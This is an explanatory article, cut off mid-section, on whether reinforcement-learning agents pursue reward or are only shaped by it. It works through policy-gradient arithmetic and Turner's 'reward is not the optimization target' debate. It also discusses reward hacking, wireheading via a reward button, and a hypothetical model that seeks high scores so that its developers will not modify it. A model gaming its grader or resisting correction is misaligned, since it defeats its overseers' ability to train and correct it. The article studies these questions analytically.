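# Reward as a selection signal or as the goal of agents trained by reinforcement learning

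## How reward enters policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring process gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm uses the reward to change how the program will behave next time. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and simulated robots this way for decades, and the method is now a standard stage in making chatbots and coding agents.

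Reward changes the program, but people disagree about what the program is like afterwards. It may now seek reward, choosing actions because it expects them to score well. Or it may have acquired habits and goals that happened to score well in training but do not involve the score.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state the traditional view in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook: "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." They describe rewards as numerical values "that the agent seeks to maximize over time through its choice of actions". This is close to a theorem about the training algorithm. That the trained program itself pursues reward is a further claim, which the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed in a 2022 essay. Telling the two claims apart requires some knowledge of how the algorithm works.

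### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything else. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. A sequence of steps with a definite end, like a game of chess, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the episode. In an example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it, so if it collects three cans and then runs out of battery, its return is zero.

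The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions. In a language model, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the episode is usually one complete response. Here the policy is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts.

Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside a robot's body. The agent may know a lot about how the calculation works, but it must not be able to change it at will, because the calculation defines the task. This is an assumption of the theory, and a coding agent that runs on the same machine as its tests may be able to violate it.

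### The REINFORCE update

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters so that actions followed by above-average reward become more likely. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule, REINFORCE. For each action that the agent has taken:

change in parameters = learning rate × (return − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

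The learning rate is a small constant that sets the step size. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction to change the parameters to make this action more likely in this situation. The baseline is a reference level that does not depend on the action, typically an estimate of the policy's average return. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

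Williams proved that, for any rule of this form, the average change in the parameters never points away from higher expected reward. If all parameters share one constant learning rate, the average change points exactly along the gradient of expected reward. This theorem, which is behind the textbook sentence, treats expected reward as a function of the parameters and holds whether or not anything inside the policy represents reward.

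A policy with two actions, A and B, illustrates the rule. The policy stores one number, called a logit, for each action. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The learning rate is 0.1 and there is no baseline.

Suppose the policy samples A and receives a reward of 1. For a softmax policy, the gradient of the log-probability of A is 1 minus the probability of A for A's logit, or 0.5, and minus the probability of B for B's logit, or −0.5. Multiplying these by the learning rate of 0.1 and the reward of 1 moves the logits from 0 to 0.05 and −0.05, which raises the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.525. Other rewards for the same action give the following results.

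| Reward for taking A | Baseline | New logits of A and B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +0.05, −0.05 | 0.525 |
| 10 | none | +0.50, −0.50 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.05, +0.05 | 0.475 |

Multiplying the reward by ten has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. With a baseline of 1, a reward of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and a reward of 0 makes the actions that led to it less likely.

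The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose that A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0.5. Without a baseline, sampling A raises A's logit by 0.05 and sampling B lowers it by 0.025, for an average gain of 0.0125. With a baseline of 0.75, either sample raises it by exactly 0.0125. Baselines in practice are less exact, and a running average of recent rewards is often good enough. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) applied REINFORCE with such an average to two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote a response, and the training code subtracted the running average from the reward and scaled the update by the difference.

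In policy-gradient training, the reward is used after the action, as a multiplier on the update. It is not an input to the policy, which computes its probabilities from the observation alone. The logits in the example also do not record which rewards produced them, since +0.50 and −0.50 could come from one reward of 10 or from a longer run of small ones. A policy has access to its reward only if someone includes it in the input, for instance by writing earlier scores into the observation or by describing the grading scheme in a prompt. Agents that plan with a model of the world and of expected reward are different, because they use predictions of reward when choosing actions.

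Much practical work uses a refinement of the rule called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO takes several passes over each batch of samples, whereas the standard method makes one update per sample. To keep the repeated passes from damaging the policy, PPO clips the objective, so that a sample stops affecting the update once the probability of its action has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction. With the fraction at 20%, a good result for A in the example would stop raising A's probability at 0.60. Schulman and colleagues tested variants on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with 20% clipping averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit on the size of its updates averaged −0.39.

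### Credit assignment and exploration

A chess game may have forty moves but only one result. Working out which moves deserve credit for the result is called credit assignment, and REINFORCE does it crudely. In the version Williams gave for whole episodes, a single reward arrives at the end and multiplies the sum of the gradients from every step, so a win makes every move in the game more likely, including the blunders. Blunders turn up more often in lost games, though, so their probability falls over many games. Implementations of PPO usually assign credit more precisely by using a value function, a learned estimate of the return to expect from each state. An action then gets credit for how much better things go than the estimate for that state.

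The problem is worse for language models, because a response can run to thousands of tokens and receive a single reward. If a correct answer contains a pointless detour, or a remark about how somebody will check the answer, the update makes that passage more likely along with the rest. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried scoring intermediate reasoning steps while developing its R1 model but gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

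Policy-gradient training is also limited by exploration. Each update uses the gradient for the action the agent took, so an action the policy never samples receives no reward, and its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other actions. Williams relied on the randomness of the policy's output to provide variety, and PPO can include a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out.

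Reward can strengthen a habit of reasoning about the grader, meaning whatever process scores the outputs, only if that habit turns up in some samples. The training run in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) had 30 optimization steps, each with 128 prompts and five sampled responses per prompt, for a total of 19,200 responses. A strategy that the starting model uses in one response out of a thousand would appear about 19 times. A strategy that it uses once in a million would have about a 2% chance of appearing at all. Commercial runs are much larger, but the same reasoning applies.

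### The training of current language models

The content of the samples depends mostly on pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict the next token of existing text, without any reward. DeepSeek pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, with particular weight on long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. That corpus almost certainly includes accounts of reinforcement learning, so the network can contain a lot of information about rewards and graders before it receives any reward, which the two-action policy could not.

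Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes how a research agent was built, gives a typical recipe. The training loss counts only the tokens the assistant should produce, not the instructions or tool output. Reinforcement learning then starts from the resulting model.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward for this last stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For mathematics the check compares the answer with a known solution, and for code it usually runs unit tests, small programs that execute the model's code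 and check what it does. The third source is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model acting as judge applies the criteria one by one, and a formula combines the marks into a single number. Rubrics suit open-ended tasks, but they depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on verifiable rewards keeps the objective of RLHF and changes only the source of the reward. Many groups now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's variant of PPO, which needs no value function. The model answers the same prompt several times. *ArrowGEV* (2026) gives a formula that replaces return minus baseline with each answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of five are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.4 and the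 standard deviation is about 0.49. Each right answer then gets a weight of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82.

The formula subtracts the group's average, so a prompt contributes nothing to the update when all five answers are right or all five are wrong. It also divides by the standard deviation, so the weights are the same whether the grader gives 10 or 1 for a right answer. GRPO's weights therefore depend only on the pattern of rewards within the group, whereas in plain REINFORCE the size of the reward matters a lot.

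The choice of grader matters more than the choice of algorithm. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rewards based on simple rules for accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the company avoided a neural reward model because it had found that one may suffer from reward hacking, meaning high scores from unintended solutions, in large-scale training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* also used a simple rule, giving 1 if the extracted answer matched the true one and 0 if it did not match or the program could not read it. Other teams use models as graders. In *Marco DeepResearch*, a fast, cheap model scores every answer and passes the doubtful cases to a stronger one.

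Even when developers can check correctness reliably, they may also want to reward brevity or style, and the policy will change to suit the mixture they choose. *DeepSeek-V4* offers three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek produced partly by setting a different length penalty for each during reinforcement learning. The resulting models reason at different lengths.

DeepSeek also replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning in its earlier pipeline with on-policy distillation. It first used GRPO to train specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own domain. In the distillation round, a model writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them. The specialists' rewards therefore affect the final model only indirectly, through the teacher's probabilities.

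## Four things "the agent optimizes reward" can mean

Sutton and Barto write that the agent always learns to maximize its reward. People use sentences like this to make at least four different claims, which concern a designer's intentions, an algorithm, a set of results and a motive.

| Name | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The reward function states what the designer wants | Ask the designer whether more reward always means a better outcome |
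| Training | The algorithm moves the parameters toward higher expected reward | Read the update rule |
| Scoring | The policies that come out of training get high reward | Run them and add up the reward |
| Pursuit | The policy chooses actions in order to get reward | Separate reward from whatever usually comes with it, and see which one the policy follows |

Hardly anyone disputes the training claim, which Williams proved for plain policy-gradient methods. The scoring claim is usually true on tasks like those in training. The disagreement is mostly about the pursuit claim, that agents trained on reward come to choose actions because they expect reward for them. On the selection reading, reward determines which computations training strengthens, but that does not make reward the trained agent's goal.

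In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defends the selection reading. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without planning ahead. Turner also argues against the specification claim, but a reader can accept either argument without the other.

### A lookup table that scores well

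A very small policy can show that being trained on reward and scoring well on it do not imply pursuing it. Suppose a robot's policy is a table with two rows. The first row is for when the robot sees a piece of trash and can grab it or walk past. The second is for when it is holding the trash and can carry it to the bin or drop it. Each row holds two logits, starts with equal probabilities for its two options, and learns like the two-action policy in the REINFORCE example, without a baseline. The reward for an episode is 1 if the trash ends up in the bin and 0 otherwise.

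At first the robot succeeds in a quarter of its episodes. A failed episode has a return of 0 and leaves the robot's policy unchanged. A successful one makes grabbing and carrying more likely, and the first success raises each probability from 0.50 to 0.525. Both probabilities reach 0.90 after about 50 successes and 0.99 after about 510. Expected reward per episode rises from 0.25 to 0.81 and then to 0.98.

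The algorithm has pushed toward higher expected reward throughout training, and the resulting policy scores well. But the policy is four numbers and a rule for looking them up. It contains no estimate of reward and does not compare expected rewards. If the designer now gives a reward of 1 for walking past trash, the robot will still grab it with probability 0.99. More training would eventually change the table, but with the parameters frozen the robot's behavior would stay the same.

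This refutes the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it does not show much more than that. A large network pretrained on text that discusses graders could contain a prediction of its own reward, and whether training leads the network to use that prediction to choose actions is an empirical question.

An agent can also pursue reward without scoring well. Suppose a language model aims at reward and believes that its grader gives higher scores to long answers, but the training code deducts points for length. The model will write long answers and score badly.

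Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent". For Sutton and Barto, the agent is both the learner and the decision-maker, so it includes the update rule. The trash robot keeps getting better at collecting reward while its learning algorithm runs, but the frozen table does not. Most language models that people talk to also have frozen parameters.

Turner describes a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, at an alignment workshop. Turner objected to one of Bengio's slides, which he took to mean that reinforcement learning produces policies that maximize reward. He says Bengio was incredulous. A reader of the essay suggested that they had talked past each other. On this reading, Bengio meant that training selects the highest-reward policy it can find, and Turner meant that the policy itself need not seek reward. Turner was not persuaded, because Bengio had also made confident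 predictions about how policies would behave outside their training conditions. Only Turner's account is available, so it is hard to say who misunderstood whom. The training claim implies nothing about unfamiliar situations, while the pursuit claim implies that the agent will seek reward there too.

### Turner's test for a reward optimizer

An agent normally gets reward by completing the task, so it is hard to tell from its behavior which of the two it is pursuing. Someone who eats a slice of pizza gets the pizza and also whatever reward signal the brain releases in response. A person who wants the pizza and a person who wants the signal will both eat it.

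Turner therefore defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the pizza case, it would choose the signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. For a later public prediction, Turner defined "reliably" as more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

People may not do very well on this test. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Turner takes this as a sign that people care weakly about the experience itself, but says he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

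The definition is about behaviour, and Turner states that an agent can meet it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it. Suppose the trash robot's table has a third row, for situations with both a piece of trash and a button that triggers reward. If training includes such situations and rewards pressing the button, the robot will learn to press it. It then chooses like a reward optimizer, though its table makes no predictions. "Reliably" has to exclude such cases by requiring the same choice in situations that the agent could not have memorized.

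*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, instead defines an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, a lookup table is never an optimizer, whatever its rows contain. *an oversight in risks from learned optimization* starts from the same definition.

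*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) draws this contrast between a behavioural approach, which infers a system's objective from its choices, and an internal approach, which infers it from the algorithm inside the system. Mikulik preferred the internal approach because an account of how a system decides explains more than a generalization about its behaviour. But Turner's definition is more useful in practice, because researchers can run a forced choice on any model they can set tasks for, whereas reading a goal out of a large network is still difficult.

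The test does not quite match Turner's headline claim, which is that agents trained this way will not come to "intrinsically and primarily" value their reward signal. "Intrinsically" rules out an agent that wants reward as a means to something else. Suppose a model seeks reward instrumentally, because it expects low scores to lead its developers to modify it and wants to avoid that. In a forced choice during training, it would take the reward and skip the task, just like an agent that valued reward terminally, for its own sake. The test would therefore detect this model, even though Turner's claim does not cover it.

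"Primarily" weakens the claim in a different way. Turner expects generally intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning to have some secondary values around reward. Such an agent might change its behavior slightly to get a higher score, yet still choose the finished task if it could have only one. Evidence that a model sometimes acts for reward is therefore compatible with the essay, but evidence that it regularly chooses reward over the task would undermine it.

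### Whether a reward function states what the designer wants

Sutton and Barto treat the reward function as a statement of aims. They advise designers to use reward to tell the learner what to achieve, not how. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may learn to capture pieces and lose.

Turner's second main claim is that reward is a different type of object from a utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes from worse to better. Turner sees reward as a reinforcement schedule, a rule for which actions to strengthen and by how much. The original text concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all", but Turner later softened this to say that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI".

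The two-action example from the account of REINFORCE is only weak evidence for Turner's view. A reward of 1 made action A more likely when there was no baseline and had no effect when the baseline was 1, so the reward alone did not measure how good A was. But the zero point and unit of a utility function are also arbitrary, and adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.

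Reward shaping is better evidence, and Turner calls it the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards represent what someone ultimately prefers. Shaping means adding extra reward along the way to make learning faster. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 when this is harmless. The designer assigns every state a number called its potential, Φ. Each step from a state s to a state s′ then pays an additional

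γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

Suppose an agent moves from A to B to a goal, and receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing before. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials of A, B and the goal be 0, 0.5 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
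| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

The original return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The shaped return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.9.

On any path, each intermediate potential appears in the discounted sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels out. If the final state has a potential of 0, the sum is minus the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change. Shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

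Suppose instead that the designer gives a flat bonus of 0.5 every time the agent enters B, and the agent can walk back to A. Going straight to the goal now returns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while walking back and forth between A and B forever returns about 2.63. With the potential-based bonus, the agent gains 0.45 on each trip to B and loses 0.45, after discounting, on the way back, so pacing returns nothing.

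Nobody could infer the designer's aims from the individual rewards here. The original function gives no reward for reaching B and the shaped one gives 0.45, yet the designer wants the same thing in both cases. The total return, however, ranks the routes from A in the same order under both functions. Shaping therefore refutes the idea that each reward measures how good its state is, but not the weaker idea that the return over a whole episode expresses what the designer wants.

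In the version of REINFORCE that credits each action with the return from that point on, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the baseline, because it lowers the return from each state by that state's potential. From B onward, for example, the original return is 1 and the shaped return is 0.5, a difference equal to the potential of B. Engineers add shaping for its effect on the updates, and Turner thinks people should look at reward in general that way.

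Reward is an optimization target, in the ordinary sense, for the researchers who develop reinforcement-learning algorithms. They use reward to say what they want, and they discard algorithms that fail to get enough of it. They also want methods that need little computing power and work on many tasks. Nobody needs another program that can beat one Atari game, since someone could write that by hand, but a high score on many such games is good evidence that a method works. This counts against Turner's original wording, but it is compatible with everything in the essay about what the trained policy wants.

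### Rewards that mix means with ends

Even a designer who intends the reward function to state their aims can state the wrong ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a common mistake of this kind, rewarding a means as if it were an end. In its introductory example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes vegetables but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that rewards itself for vegetables in both cases makes this mistake in the second.

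The formal version distinguishes the reward of a state from its value. The reward r expresses the human's ends. The value V\* of a state measures how much reward a person could expect from there on with the best policy, relative to the long-run average. A proxy reward conflates the two if, apart from shifts and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V\*

with β, the degree of conflation, somewhere above 0 and up to 1.

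Marklund and colleagues then construct an environment with three states, in which the agent can move on or stay. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state a reward of −1, and the terminal state a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Once it leaves, it passes through the instrumental state to the terminal state, and from there it has to return to the common state.

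Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, the most any policy can earn. Suppose the proxy gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, a full cycle earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The degree of conflation here is only about 0.10, and any degree above about 0.06 gives the same result.

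The general theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. This happens because the agent can visit the valuable intermediate state all the time but the rewarding final state only rarely.

The mistake can come from the data as well as from a careless designer. Reward learning from human comparisons, as in RLHF, usually assumes that people choosing between two short sequences of events compare only the rewards in each. But people also think about where a sequence leaves them. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the data consist of enough single-step comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant. In the three-state environment, the worst outcome then follows as soon as M is slightly above 1, for any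 small ε.

Potential-based shaping guides the agent along the route a person would take because it subtracts reward when the agent leaves a valuable state. A reward equal to the state's value fails to guide the agent this way because the agent receives it again at every step it spends there, like the flat bonus for entering B.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for realistic cases. They also assume that the agent ends up with the policy that maximizes the proxy, which a real training run may never reach. And they assume that a function r of the human's ends exists, so their work belongs to the tradition that Turner criticizes. Still, they and Turner both warn that the numbers in a reward function may be a poor guide to what anyone wants. Their results don't address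 whether the agent pursues reward, since a lookup table with a high probability of staying in the instrumental state would do exactly as much harm as an agent that wanted the reward.

### Earlier statements of the distinction

In the essay, Turner credits conversations with Quintin Pope and leaves open who had the idea. Turner also cites Mikulik in a footnote, who had drawn much of the same distinction three years earlier.

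Mikulik's slogan is that "optimised" does not mean "optimising". People have thoroughly optimized bottle caps, but a bottle cap does not try to do anything. Evolution optimized humans for replication, but humans mostly pursue other things. In Mikulik's machine learning example, an agent gets reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always red during training. In new mazes, the exits are blue and red objects lie elsewhere. The agent may still find the exit, wander ineffectively, or go competently to the red objects. Training rewarded the same behavior in all three cases, so we cannot predict from the reward function which will happen.

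A policy has no access to the reward when it acts, but it could still pursue reward if it contained a prediction of it, just as farmers work toward harvests they cannot yet see. Mikulik therefore goes too far in concluding that reward cannot be the policy's objective because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. The lack of access does imply that the policy would have to have learned such a prediction, and that training does not automatically produce one.

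*Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Mikulik co-wrote, supplied the technical vocabulary. The training algorithm is the base optimizer and its target is the base objective. If the trained model is itself goal-directed, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its own goal, which may differ, is the mesa-objective. Eric Drexler made a similar point the same year in section 18 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, describing rewards as "not … sources of value to agents" but as signals that guide training.

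In *All of Chris van Merwijk's Comments + Replies*, van Merwijk objects that the 2019 paper already contained all of the basic conceptual point of Turner's essay. Turner answers that the improbability of wireheading (an agent's direct control of its own reward signal) is only half of the essay. The other half is that reward functions and utility functions are different types of object, and the 2019 paper calls reward an "objective" throughout.

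Van Merwijk regards this as a matter of words. Two people can disagree about whether reward is an objective function, agree that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations in the model, and so expect the same things to happen. He adds that the 2019 paper's account of deception depends on this mechanism, since it describes a model that training reinforces because the model understands the training process.

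Turner accepts that the 2019 group had good implicit models of the mechanism, but thinks their wording hid it. Turner had repeatedly met people who called the point obvious and then made the mistake. Van Merwijk suspects that people often fail to get an idea from one explanation, work it out alone, write a new explanation, and then believe the earlier one lacked the idea. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, was pleasantly surprised, and gave more credit to earlier thinkers.

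Van Merwijk has the stronger argument about pursuit, because the 2019 texts do separate what training selects for from what the trained system seeks. Turner's essay added criticism of treating reward as a statement of aims, and it focused on the update rule. The essay's first version said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general description of policy gradients. The update changes whichever parameters would make the chosen action more likely, including some that had little to do with choosing it.

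### What corrects an agent and what it aims at

The word "objective" is ambiguous in this exchange because it can mean either what corrects a learner or what the learner aims at. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) gives these separate names. Target states are the states an agent's actions aim to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is the quantity that counts as success for the agent itself, whatever its trainer may want. For an animal, this might be the value a reward signal conveys when it eats the ice cream.

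On this account, Turner is right that agents do not typically learn to pursue reward as such, so reward is not a target state. But it is a success metric, and not just a force that shapes habits, for two reasons. First, an agent that keeps learning has to choose between pursuing what it already knows to be good and trying something that may turn out better, and it needs a common quantity to compare them. Second, animals seem to guide their behavior by simple internal measures of value, which neuroscientists call a common currency.

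The first argument does not settle much about policies trained by policy gradients, because PPO's exploration bonus does not require the policy to weigh anything. Reward is a target of the learning process in that case, which is the training claim. The argument is stronger for agents that learn continuously and estimate the value of their options as they act.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on what reward corresponds to in people and animals, separates the two roles more sharply. In standard theory, the same number teaches the learner and is what the learner tries to get. De Font-Reaulx holds that in natural agents the signal is only evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which is the real target. De Font-Reaulx compares this to sight, where signals from the retina update a person's sense of how far away an object is, but the person is judging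 the distance, not the signals.

The update rule can stay the same. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method for learning estimates of value, the correction to the estimate for a state is

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

where r is the reward and V(s) and V(s′) are the current estimates for this state and the next one. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with a reward of 1, and all its estimates start at 0. The correction is 1, and from then on the sound predicts something good. Nothing in this calculation determines whether the mouse is after the reward signal or after whatever the signal is evidence of.

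The two can diverge when the signal misleads. De Font-Reaulx's example is a learner whose basic value lies in healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. Its estimates then fail to converge on health, and an observer would probably say that it aims at sugar. Arguing that it still aims at health requires a second way for the learner to correct itself. De Font-Reaulx proposes reflection, as when someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. The trash robot has no second way because only reward changes its table, but a language model might get one from pretraining.

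## The argument that trained agents will not seek reward

Turner's essay contains a correction and a prediction. The correction is that reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seekers by definition, and the trash robot's lookup table is enough to establish that. The prediction is that capable agents trained by policy gradients will end up caring mainly about other things. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner supports the prediction with several informal arguments, which amount to four premises:

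1. Reward affects a policy only by changing its parameters.
2. Each change strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
3. Early in training, those computations concern the task, because the agent does not yet know about reward.
4. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy assume more exploration than real agents do.

Turner concludes that by default an agent will be motivated by things that accompanied reward in training, such as clean floors, and that reward itself will be at most a secondary motive.

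### The robot and the button

Turner begins with the example of getting pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in your brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led you there. You were probably thinking that it would be fun to see your friends and that the pizza shop was nearby, so you become more likely to act on thoughts like those. If you were instead thinking "eating pizza will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would be strengthened, and Turner accepts that you could gradually become a reward optimizer. But you would also have been thinking about where the shop was, so the update would strengthen some ordinary thoughts too.

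The main example is a trash-collecting robot more sophisticated than the lookup table. A person trains it by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner proposes calling the button's signal a "cognition-updater" because "reward" suggests something the robot must enjoy. While the robot works, its network processes information about trash and cans, so each press strengthens rules such as "if there is trash near the center of view, grab it".

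Now suppose the robot becomes clever enough to predict that if it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to press the button again. But training has strengthened only computations about trash, so this prediction gives the robot no reason to press the button or to want anyone else to press it.

Turner admits that an accident could change this. If the robot bumps into the button early in training, the update will make it more likely to press it again, as with any other rewarded action. He therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it, as parents keep cocaine away from small children. The example depends on the robot learning to care about trash before it learns about the button.

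### Policies that can see their reward

The premise that reward acts only through parameter updates follows from the REINFORCE rule, as long as the policy never observes its reward. Some policies do observe it. For example, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, might choose repeatedly between two levers, only one of which gives reward. The rewarded lever changes from time to time, and the network's input includes its past rewards. After REINFORCE training, such a network can switch levers after a few failures even though its parameters are frozen. A simple network without the reward history would keep pulling the old lever until further training changed it.

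Coding agents are in a similar position when they run tests, read the failures and try again within one episode. Turner limits the essay to model-free algorithms, but that does not exclude these cases, since a model-free algorithm can train the recurrent network. The network may still not be a reward optimizer, because it never has to choose between reward and a finished task. But its behavior changes in response to reward without any parameter update, so the premise is false for policies that receive their scores as input.

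### Computations that did not exist before

The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Read strictly, this implies that a network that has never computed anything about reward cannot learn to do so. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, questioned this in a comment on the essay. He asked why, by this reasoning, Turner was not surprised that the language model GPT-3 came to use the meanings of words. GPT-3 started from random parameters, which contained no computations about meaning to strengthen.

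For reasons like this one, Turner corrected the essay in November 2022 to acknowledge that reward can create new lines of thought as well as strengthen existing ones.

The rest of the argument concerns which computations are easiest to build. Turner expects updates to reuse concepts that the network already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. He also argues that training builds the features that a choice requires. A maze policy has to represent exits and walls to move right when the exit is on the right but not when a wall is there. It has no comparable need to represent the number in the computer's reward register.

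The maze argument works because the layout of the maze fully determines which move earns the reward. With human raters, the content of the task often doesn't fully determine the reward. If raters prefer confident answers, a feature that predicts their reactions helps a model choose the answer they will reward, and training can build that feature for the same reason that it builds a wall detector in the maze. The premise is therefore reasonable as a claim about what training finds easily, but it doesn't rule out a network learning to compute things about reward.

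### Models that already know about reward

Turner considered why an agent would not think about reward from the start. He asked why a robot working in a blue room would not instead think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab the trash", and why reward would not strengthen that thought. Without some reason to expect thoughts about reward in particular, he saw no reason to consider either possibility. People also seemed to form values without thinking about reward, since they come to value friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

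Christiano thought the human case was weak evidence, because human brains do much more than learn from reward. The fear of death, for example, did not seem to him to be a product of reward learning.

The comparison with the blue wall is fair for a network that starts from random parameters, but not for a language model, whose pretraining text describes rewards and graders at length. In the 2022 essay, Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyze what pretraining would change. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that sufficiently intelligent policies would have the concept of reward, because they would know about machine learning and their own situation. Turner agreed that they would think about reward, but still denied that training would automatically turn those thoughts into terminal goals.

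Three years later, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdrew the argument based on early training. He had pictured a robot that learns everything from a reward button, and had not understood that language models already have concepts like reward when reinforcement learning begins.

The essay's account of the pizza also applies to thoughts about reward, once a model has them. If a model reasons "the grader will probably check only the final number, so I should get that right" and then scores well, the update makes that kind of reasoning more likely.

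A small calculation illustrates how much the starting point matters. Suppose a policy sometimes reasons about the task, which earns 0.9 on average, and sometimes reasons about what the grader will accept, which earns 1. Let *p* be the probability of grader reasoning and *η* the learning rate. If each update follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the gap between the two logits changes in favor of grader reasoning by

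2*η* × (1 − 0.9) × *p*(1 − *p*)

The change is tiny when *p* is small, because the policy rarely produces the reasoning that the reward would strengthen. With a learning rate of 0.4, grader reasoning grows to half of the responses in roughly the following times.

| Grader reasoning at the start | Updates until it reaches one half |
|---|---|
| 1 response in 10 | 170 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,350 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12.5 million |

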